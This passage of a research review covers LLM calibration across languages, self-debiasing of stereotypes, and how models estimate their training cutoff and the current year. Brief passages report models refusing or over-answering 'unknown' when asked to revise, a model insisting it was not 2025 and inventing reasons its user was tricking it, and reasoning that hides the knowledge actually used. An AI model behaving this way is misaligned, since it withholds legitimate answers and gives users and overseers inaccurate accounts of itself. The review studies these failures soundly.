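Calibration also varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models on multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table shows the ECE for five of them on questions in 15 languages.

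| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

The gap may have shrunk between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 because Qwen2.5's pretraining text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119. On a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3's confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better in languages with more web text (rank correlation 0.66).

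LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A low ECE can be misleading, because a model that is rarely sure of anything in a language can be fairly well calibrated there without being much use. LLaMA3's ECE was 8% in Yoruba, lower than in French, but it got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, close to guessing.

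For most languages other than English, confidence measured about three-quarters of the way through the network, or somewhat later, matched accuracy better than confidence measured at the final layer. In English the final layer was best. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training focused on English reshapes the last layers at the expense of other languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) supports this with evidence that fine-tuning models on instructions in widely used languages made them considerably more confident in languages with little text, with little or no gain in accuracy.

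GPT-4o's confident wording is also less reliable in Mandarin than in English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of the answers it phrased with strong confidence in English were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin. Mandarin text isn't scarce, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

Evidence on regions is weaker, partly because few studies measure confidence. *ListQA* (2026) found that models of every family and size recalled facts about Africa and Asia least well and facts about the Americas and Europe best. South America often scored highest, which is hard to explain by the amount of text alone, though there were few questions about it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), a study of conflict reports from West Africa, examined confidence. Recalibrating the models' probabilities reduced their error by an average of 27% for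 Cameroon and 17% for Nigeria, so the original confidence was probably further off for Cameroon.

In contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four open models fabricated more figures about countries in the Global North than in the Global South. But its scoring was less strict about precision when the true figure was small, as figures for patents or computing capacity often are in poorer countries, so the result may be weak evidence of what the models knew.

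Benchmarks can also hide regional errors, just as the invented average hid the rare topics. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that only 8.4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual recall, are about the Global South. Over a third of those are about Colombia. A model could become much worse on other Global South countries with little effect on its overall score.

### Thin text and lopsided text

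So far, the questions have had known answers. Many practical questions ask for a judgement instead, such as how likely a new business is to fail. In Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, the test is whether a model judges both sides of such a question consistently. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios and asked separately for the probability of a good outcome and of the matching bad one. Their score is

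score = P(good) − [100 − P(bad)]

A model that estimates a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure scores +10, because the two add up to 110%. In 15 further scenarios that included the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated that rate and the average score was zero. Without a stated rate, 14 models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

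A positive score means that a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions, relative to its answer to the opposite question. Cho and Koshiyama call such scores optimistic, which overstates what they measure. If a business had an even chance of success and a model put success at 80% and failure at 20%, the model would be very optimistic but would score zero. The researchers also note that GPT-5.4 mini rated both good and bad outcomes above 50% on average. The results do show that models can repeat a probability they are given but become inconsistent when they have to produce one.

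The inconsistency doesn't come only from pretraining text. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen models tested and raised it in all four Llama models, though about 40% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were unusable. Scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama count as about a third of its score of +10.

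The scenarios have no known answers, so the benchmark can't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. That is a separate question from how much the model has read. Suppose it has read 20 reports of public gatherings in a small country, and 16 describe violence. Allowing for the small sample, the share of violent gatherings could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. But if journalists are four times as likely to report a violent gathering as a peaceful one, the true share is 50%, outside that range. With 2,000 reports in the same proportions, the range narrows to between 78% and 82%, so the model would have good statistical grounds for more confidence in the wrong figure.

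A model that adjusted its confidence according to how much it had read would be less sure in the first case and more sure in the second. To get to 50%, it would have to account for what journalists leave out. Terrorism and plane crashes get heavy coverage, so a model could correctly lower its confidence on every obscure topic and still badly overestimate deaths from these two causes.

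## What happens when a model is told to correct its own bias?

The simplest way to get a model to correct for a skew is to tell it to. Researchers have mostly tried this with social stereotypes, because benchmarks for those already exist. In self-debiasing, a prompt or a change in how the model selects words makes it use its own recognition of a bias to reduce that bias.

The correction formula estimates the true frequency of something in the world, while bias benchmarks usually reward a model for treating two groups alike or for declining to guess. These goals can conflict. For example, a model that writes "her" for nine nurses in ten roughly matches employment in the United States but fails a test that requires it to ignore gender.

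### Recognising bias in a text

A model can't use its recognition of a bias unless it has some. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested for this by showing models a passage and then asking, for example, whether it contained a threat. They took the model's verdict from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(threat) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

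The passages came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and were labeled by Perspective API, an automatic scorer of online comments. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of the six attributes tested, including toxicity, threats and profanity. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and a T5 model with 11 billion averaged 87.3%. None of these models had been post-trained as an assistant, so they had learned what a threat or an insult looks like from pretraining. The test was fairly easy, since the team used only the passages that the scorer rated most and least likely to have each attribute. The labels were also imperfect, since the scorer's toxicity ratings had correlated with people's at only 0.65 in earlier research.

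### Steering away from a biased prompt

Schick and colleagues then used this knowledge to change what a model writes. At each step, their algorithm computes the probability of every possible next word twice. The first time, the model sees the text as it stands. The second time, the text follows a sentence that invites the bias, such as a statement that the following text contains a threat. For each word w, the algorithm takes the difference:

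Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | biased prompt and text)

If the biased prompt makes a word likelier, Δ is negative, and the algorithm scales that word down:

new weight of w = α × p(w | text), where α = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0 and α = e^(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

It then rescales the weights to add up to one. The decay constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and α never went below 0.01 in the experiments.

If the biased prompt raises a word's probability from 0.04 to 0.10, Δ is −0.06. With λ at 50, the multiplier is e^(−3), or about 0.05, so the word's weight falls from 0.04 to about 0.002. If the algorithm penalises no other word, rescaling changes this only slightly. The table shows the same word at different values of λ, along with results for GPT-2's continuations of 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. The fourth column gives the share of continuations with an undesired attribute,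 averaged over the six attributes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| λ | Multiplier | Word's new probability | Undesired continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 4% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.2% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 (the minimum) | 0.04% | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Human raters read continuations of 100 of these prompts and found undesired attributes 12.7% of the time with the correction at λ = 100, compared with 25.2% without it. They also rated the corrected text slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

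Schick and colleagues give three reasons for asking for biased text and then moving away from it, rather than asking for unbiased text. Language models of the time often handled negation badly, much as the picture-matching models that Kamath and colleagues tested failed to account for the word "not". The indirect method also makes it easy to correct for several attributes at once. Most importantly, in their view, introducing a text as "not racist" implies that someone might think it was, which changes what a reader expects, or a model predicts, will come next.

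The model determines the direction of the correction, but its strength depends on a constant that the researchers choose. The algorithm also uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas a correction for selection rates would use their ratio. With λ at 50, a word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 keeps 61% of its weight, even though it has become 100 times as likely. The word in the worked example keeps only 5% after becoming 2.5 times as likely.

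The uneven results on CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype test, are therefore unsurprising. The test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Self-debiasing lowered the rate from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and from about 60% to under 57% for two versions of a similar model, BERT. On age, the smaller BERT fell from 55.2% to 48.3%, slightly past the target. On sexual orientation, all three models got worse, and the smaller BERT rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suggest that the prompt was a poor match for these pairs. Some pairs compare a sentence saying that gay men can't be trusted with one saying the same of straight men, and a prompt that invites discrimination by sexual orientation makes both sentences more likely.

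RoBERTa started with the strongest bias and improved the most. The researchers suspect that it had seen more biased text in training and was therefore better at recognising such text. If so, a skew in the training text can also help a model correct that skew.

### Asking in plain words

Later models could follow an ordinary instruction to avoid bias. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answers people prefer. The team tried each task with no instruction, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a prompt to reason about how to avoid bias before answering. It never told the models what bias meant or how it would score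 them.

One experiment used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that can prompt stereotyped answers. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The answer isn't in the text, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 0 when a model shows no leaning and 1 when all its answers follow a negative stereotype. Without an instruction to avoid bias, the score stayed near 0 in models smaller than 22 billion parameters and rose to about 0.2 in larger ones. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction lowered the score by about 43%, and the instruction combined with reasoning lowered it by about 84%.

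In another experiment, models filled in a pronoun in sentences about workers, such as a nurse whose shift was ending. The team measured the correlation between how likely a model was to choose "her" for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation, according to official US statistics. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. In the largest model, asking for an unbiased answer and prompting it to reason brought the correlation close to 0, mainly because the model switched to "their". Asking it instead to use female pronouns with a stated probability, such as 90% for a nurse, brought the correlation close to 1.

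The same model could therefore match the statistics or ignore them, depending on the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which is better, since that depends on the context. The prompt for matching the statistics included the correct percentage for each occupation, so the experiment shows that a model can make a correction when told how large it should be, but not that the model could have worked out the percentage from its own training.

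In the last experiment, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a popular class, and the researchers changed only whether the student was Black or white. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend the Black student. When the prompt said recommendations must in no way depend on race or gender, and the model reasoned first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people might want such a preference to make up for past injustice, but it still departs from the instruction to ignore race.

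Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-correct emerges at 22 billion parameters. The pronoun test supports this best, because the bias was about the same at every size and the instruction reduced it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. On BBQ, smaller models had almost no measured bias to reduce. In the test comparing the treatment of Black and white students, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters treated the two groups about equally with or without the instruction. The threshold is specific to these models and their training. Schick and colleagues corrected bias in much smaller models by changing the decoding, which doesn't require a model to follow instructions.

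### When nobody knows the size of the bias

People also overcorrect. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 review by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke of experiments in which researchers warned people about something that might bias their judgement. In some experiments the warning removed the bias, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that the thought came from something arbitrary, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have.

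People who are warned about a bias know which way to adjust, but not how far. In the invented banana example, 9% of bananas are green, but the text mentions green 60 times and yellow 40 times. A reader who knows only that the text overstates green might divide the green mentions by 3 and conclude that 33% of bananas are green, or divide by 60 and conclude that 2% are.

In the law school results, the instruction did little to determine the size of the correction. With the same plain instruction throughout and no reasoning, the largest model was 15 points less likely to recommend the Black student after 50 steps of RLHF. After about 600 steps it treated the two students equally, and after 1,000 it was 10 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Equal treatment depended on when training stopped, and only someone already measuring the gap could have known when to stop.

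Instructions worked better on BBQ and the pronoun test because both offer a neutral answer. "Can't be determined" is correct however strong the stereotype is, and "their" avoids the choice between "his" and "her". A model can give these answers without estimating the size of its bias. The professor's question required a yes or a no, so the model had no neutral option. Many corrections for reporting bias also have no neutral answer. Someone who asks how many people terrorism kills needs a number, and a model that has learned only that the news exaggerates terrorism might still give one that is far too high or far too low.

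### Does reasoning correct a bias or justify it?

Prompting the models to reason nearly doubled the effect of the instruction on BBQ. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that letting models reason before answering can reduce bias on tests of association by up to 91%, though the effect varied with the model and the topic. But Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking GPT-3 models to think step by step made their answers more stereotyped. They suspect that the wording of the prompts explains most of the difference, because their own prompt began the reasoning with the aim of avoiding bias and the GPT-3 prompt did not.

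Models often stick with a stereotype once their reasoning has started from one. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models of seven and eight billion parameters by writing the first sentence of the reasoning for them. For example, in a question about two candidates for chief executive, the reasoning might begin with the claim that the job requires dominance and so favours the man. On the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, one such sentence lowered accuracy by as much as 11.6%. In 12% to 33% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning then included a word such as "wait" or "but", which the team treats as a sign that the model had noticed a problem. Even then, the model usually went on to justify the stereotype.

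Forcing a sentence into a model's reasoning is artificial, so the team also examined ordinary answers. Qwen3-8B made 89 errors on 1,000 BBQ questions, and its reasoning relied on a stereotype in 29% of those errors. A person reading the reasoning would have seen no stereotype in the other 71%. Some of those may have been plain mistakes, but a model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what produced its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which cutting out half of a model's chain of thought barely affected its performance.

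Feng and colleagues also asked the models to revise their finished answers. The table shows percentage scores before and after revision. The average covers six tests of fairness and two of general ability. UnQover contains only questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, while BBQ also includes questions that the text does answer.

| Model | Average of eight tests | BBQ | UnQover |
|---|---|---|---|
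| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 → 64.0 | 95.2 → 91.0 | 97.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 → 70.9 | 90.6 → 63.7 | 93.9 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 70.4 → 63.7 | 91.2 → 89.0 | 83.9 → 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 → 42.8 | 69.8 → 50.2 | 33.5 → 57.8 |

Every average fell. Qwen2.5 and Llama did better on UnQover but much worse on BBQ, as would happen if they had started to answer "unknown" too readily. That would also be overcorrection, since a model that doesn't name the grandson when the text identifies him has ignored evidence to avoid a stereotype. Feng and colleagues report that models often responded to such requests by refusing or by rewriting their answers incoherently. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how the much larger models of late 2026 would respond.

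As a remedy, the team trained Qwen3-8B to correct its own bias in three stages. They first fine-tuned it to answer without bias and to repair a biased answer when asked, using 10,000 BBQ questions with explanations written by GPT-4o. Next, they took pairs of good and bad reasoning and trained only on the part after the biased step, so that the model would learn to change course while keeping the sound reasoning before it. Finally, the model practised on questions without labels. It revised a deliberately biased answer several times, and the team kept the last version for training if the conclusion had stopped changing. A stable conclusion can still be wrong, but performance got steadily worse when the team skipped this filter.

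The trained model averaged 81.7% on the eight tests, up from 77.5%. Asking it to correct itself added only another 0.4 points. Most of the improvement was in the model's first answers and came mainly from the initial fine-tuning, which had already raised the average to 80.6%. The main benefit for self-correction was that asking the model to do it no longer made its answers worse. The model's errors on the 1,000 BBQ questions also fell from 89 to 26, though it had trained on that benchmark.

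### Associations that remain

A model can pass tests that ask about bias directly and still show bias in other tasks. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked what they think of a group, from implicit bias, which appears in tasks that don't ask. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same distinction to GPT-4, which showed no bias on three leading benchmarks but did show bias on measures adapted from tests of implicit bias in people. The paper does not claim that the mechanism is the same in people and models.

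Post-training can reduce a model's explicit bias while increasing its implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a model before and after post-training. The post-trained model agreed less often with statements that linked a race to something negative. But in the implicit test, where the model had to assign the words "black" and "white" to other words, it assigned "black" to the negative words 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before post-training. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

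According to the paper, the post-trained model represented "black" and "white" in such prompts as colours rather than races, so its training to avoid racial bias had no effect. When the prompts made race explicit, the figure fell to 38.5%. That is below 50%, so naming race seems to have led to another overcorrection. Part of the 91.4% may also reflect what "black" and "white" suggest as colours, as in a black mood or a white lie, and so be weaker evidence of how the model treats people.

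*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes a newer method, adapted from the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words and images into two groups as fast as they can, and most are slower when Black faces and good words belong in the same group than when white faces and good words do. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can't be timed in quite the same way, so Lai and his co-workers measured how much reasoning the models wrote. The models wrote more when the information went against a common stereotype than when it fit one.

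The result suggests that the model still expects the stereotyped pairing, even if its final answer is fair. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this result. It found that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to go over their reasoning repeatedly when it conflicts with that guess. If a stereotype supplies the guess, the extra reasoning could be the model overcoming it. A long chain of thought would then be a sign of correction as well as bias, and its length alone wouldn't show whether the correction had succeeded.

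The human test is itself disputed. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used ...* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of 109,000 sessions covering 39 topics, which suggests that scores depend more on people's deliberate efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. A model might likewise reason for longer because post-training has made it careful about sensitive topics. But this would explain Lai's result only if the model were more careful about pairings that break a stereotype than about those that fit one.

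### Using a base rate and condemning it

A model may aim for accuracy in one answer and equal treatment in the next unless it is told which to aim for. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) looked for this in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind current models. The researchers asked the models to imagine a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude at 67%. The researchers then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and asked again.

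In another experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they were told about a person who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who performed surgery. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this person was on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every item, and Claude's was 1. People in an earlier study gave the same person median ratings of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the kind of reasoning they then condemned.

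The doctor example is weaker evidence than it looks, because of what the models believed about nurses. By Bayes' rule,

odds of doctor after the news = odds before × P(surgery | doctor) / P(surgery | nurse)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. Starting from GPT-4o's 73%, news that the man had performed surgery would make him 98.8% likely to be the doctor. The same news about the woman would make her 91.7% likely, so the base rate would still matter. But in at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Anyone who has performed surgery must then be a doctor, and the man and the woman are equally certain to be one. By the models' own figures, the person they rated was wrong, and a low score for accuracy was consistent with their beliefs. (The models didn't always follow those figures themselves.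 In one order of questions, Claude's median answer was 95% when it should have been 100%.)

One of Vitali and Banaji's preliminary studies avoids the problem. In it, the person said that a man who had carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete was more likely to do it for a living than a woman who had done the same. Plenty of people do such things without being butchers, firefighters or construction workers, so the share of men in the job should affect the answer. Both models still condemned the person about as harshly as in the doctor example, whereas people were milder about these jobs than about doctors. The models didn't give their own estimates for these jobs, so we can't tell from this study whether they contradicted themselves. But the results suggest that the models were reacting to a statement that sounded like a stereotype, whether or not the statistics supported it.

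## Can a model correct an outdated sense of the current year?

The date is a cleaner test of correction than social bias, because it has one right answer and the direction of the skew is known. In tests of social bias, it is often unclear what a corrected answer should be. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. People keep writing about any given month for years, in court reports, annual reviews and histories, but a model trained soon after that month has seen only the earliest of this text. The last months before the cutoff are therefore underrepresented, and a model that judged its cutoff by the amount of text about each month would place it too early.

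To use invented figures, suppose that k months after a given month, people have written this share of everything they will ever write about it:

share = 1 − exp(−k/12)

Suppose the share of the eventual text about a month that exists t months later is 1 − e^(−t/12), which is 8% after one month, 63% after a year and 95% after three years. A model that places its cutoff where coverage is half of normal will be 12 × ln 2 = 8.3 months early. It can correct the error by adding 8.3 months, but only if it has learned the curve. If text built up half as fast, with 24 in place of 12, the same method would be 16.6 months early. A model could in principle learn the curve from dated documents, which show, for example, how quickly text about 2015 built up in the following years.

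The model would then have to allow for the time since its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) lists release dates about four months after the developer's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 and a year after for Llama 3.3. People then use a model for months or years. Without a date in its prompt, a model should therefore guess a year somewhat later than the last one its training data covers.

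### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff for each model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, for example, gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. But a model's knowledge of a particular source can be much older than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. They call that month the effective cutoff. The effective cutoff was mid-2019 for RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

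They found two causes. Web crawls from 2023 contain many old pages, including years-old copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers' filters for removing duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Models trained on the Pile, an older dataset, did match the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, because the Pile deliberately included that copy three times. Models trained on a version without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify those results without the training data.

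A model may have newer knowledge that it doesn't use by default. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 20,000 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's data ran to September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning the date, improved its score for that year by up to 62% on other questions. The model could already sometimes answer the training questions correctly, because the team had selected them for this, so the training mainly taught it which of its answers to prefer. This corrected a skew, but it relied on researchers who knew the right year.

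Pęzik and colleagues looked for cutoffs using 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. They suggest that partial cutoffs, like the one in February 2023, may correspond to different phases of training. However, at least 11 models from nine companies had their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time, so a shared data source or a change in question difficulty may be a better explanation.

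The team also asked the models for their own cutoffs:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
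| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

No model in the full comparison gave a later date than its developer did. Thin coverage of recent months would lead models to give dates that are too early, but other causes are possible. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date September 2021 from text about ChatGPT, since that was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

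Telling a model that it has a particular cutoff can also affect which facts it gives. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

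### The year in a model's grammar

What a model knows is separate from what year it assumes it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this assumed year in two ways. First, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of a past verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The implied year is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely. Second, they asked for the current year in ten different ways and averaged the answers to get the stated year.

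Across 13 base models, the year implied by the verb test was within about 10 months of the true cutoff on average, while the method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years. This is probably because the verb test compares two tenses for the same year. When there is little text about a year, both tenses become rarer, but the balance between them may not change much. The verb test's estimate was still too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one.

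The models can be this accurate without correcting anything. The researchers counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text for OLMo 2, an open model. The counts implied that the current year was 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second. The 7-billion-parameter model implied 2022 and 2024. It apparently learned a pattern in its training text that happens to be only slightly skewed.

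Base models did much worse when asked directly for the year. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. Its training data ran to 2023, but the most common year in the second stage of its pretraining text was 2010. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time, the most common year in those conversations.

To find out why, the team repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. After training on conversations that contained no years, the model consistently answered 2021. When the team shifted every year in the conversations by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount. Training the model to follow instructions had made its answers consistent, and the years in the conversations had shifted those answers to a particular year.

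The implied and stated years also depend on different mechanisms inside the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year largely controls the tense. When the researchers replaced its value with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense usually changed to match. They compare this to how models recall facts, with the year as the subject and the tense as a stored fact about it. They also switched off parts of the network to see which ones mattered for the direct question, and found no consistent pattern. The parts that mattered varied with the question's wording and were often at the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

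### Changing the year

The team then tried to move both years to new targets in the 1-billion-parameter model. The simplest method was to put the target year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. A model fine-tuned with dated system prompts stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets between 1900 and 2250, but its implied year was right for only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so the few successes were for targets close to the year the model already implied.

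The team also tried fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years and weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to replace a particular association. Each table cell gives the stated year, then the implied year.

| Target | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
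| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the stated year to within a year of all eight targets tested, but the implied year matched the target exactly only when the target was 2029. Editing the links between years and tenses brought the implied year to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

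Newer and larger models did better, but not consistently. With only a date in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time, but the 27B model implied it for 53.3% of targets and the 9B model for only 1.1%. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### Which year does a model reason with?

The verb test may measure only a grammatical habit. Nearly all text about 1995 is in the past tense, so a model told that the year is 1988 might calculate ages and deadlines correctly from 1988 and still continue "In 1995 there" with "was". The researchers didn't test such calculations. The 1.7% figure shows that an association can persist despite an explicit instruction, as some stereotyped associations do, but it doesn't show how often a model would get the date wrong in practice.

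Some of the study's other results support this objection. The team asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and an answer that used to be correct 81% of the time. When a sentence named an event instead of a year, the models preferred the past tense even for the 2026 Winter Olympics, which were still in the future at their cutoff. So the implied year doesn't predict which facts a model treats as current or which events it treats as past.

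However, the result held for several other sentence templates, and the past and present forms still tracked the cutoff when the verb came before the year. Models may also fail to apply a date they have been given. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a model that repeatedly denied it was 2025 and made up reasons why he must be tricking it.

*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related failure. Several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, answered yes to the question in the title and also to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would assume that "December" meant the most recent one. The post reports few systematic tests, and the models had to answer in one word. A better test would use questions whose answers depend on today's date, with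 and without that date in the prompt.

### Asking a model to forget recent years

Researchers have also told models to act as if their cutoff were earlier than it is, mostly to test forecasting on past events. The method also shows how much an instruction about time changes a model's answers. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models and counted a success when the instruction moved the answer towards the earlier date. The average success rate was 82.5% for direct facts, such as who was president, and 70.0% for words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok". It was only 19.2% for questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

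Models trained to reason did better on this last kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. But telling an ordinary model to think step by step can lower its accuracy. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a filtered set of the same questions. It chose the right answer 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 25.1% when also asked to reason step by step. They suspect the reasoning brought up later events. When GPT-4o first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates, it reached 66.4%.

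Even when a model changes its answer, its later knowledge may still have an effect. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to make forecasts using only what they knew before 2023. On average, the models still did better on questions whose outcomes were probably in their training data than on questions about events after their cutoffs. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. When the models wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of it contained no forbidden information, yet the advantage remained. It was larger in models trained to reason.

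The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that came after both cutoffs, which suggests that leaked knowledge explains much of the difference.

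These experiments move the date backwards, so the model has to suppress things it knows. Correcting an outdated sense of the present means moving the date forwards, which may be easier because the model can do it by treating its newest facts as possibly out of date. In the Stanford fine-tuning experiment, a target year of 2058 moved the model's implied year to 2050, while a target of 1988 left it at 2020. But a target of 2223 was too far ahead to have any effect.

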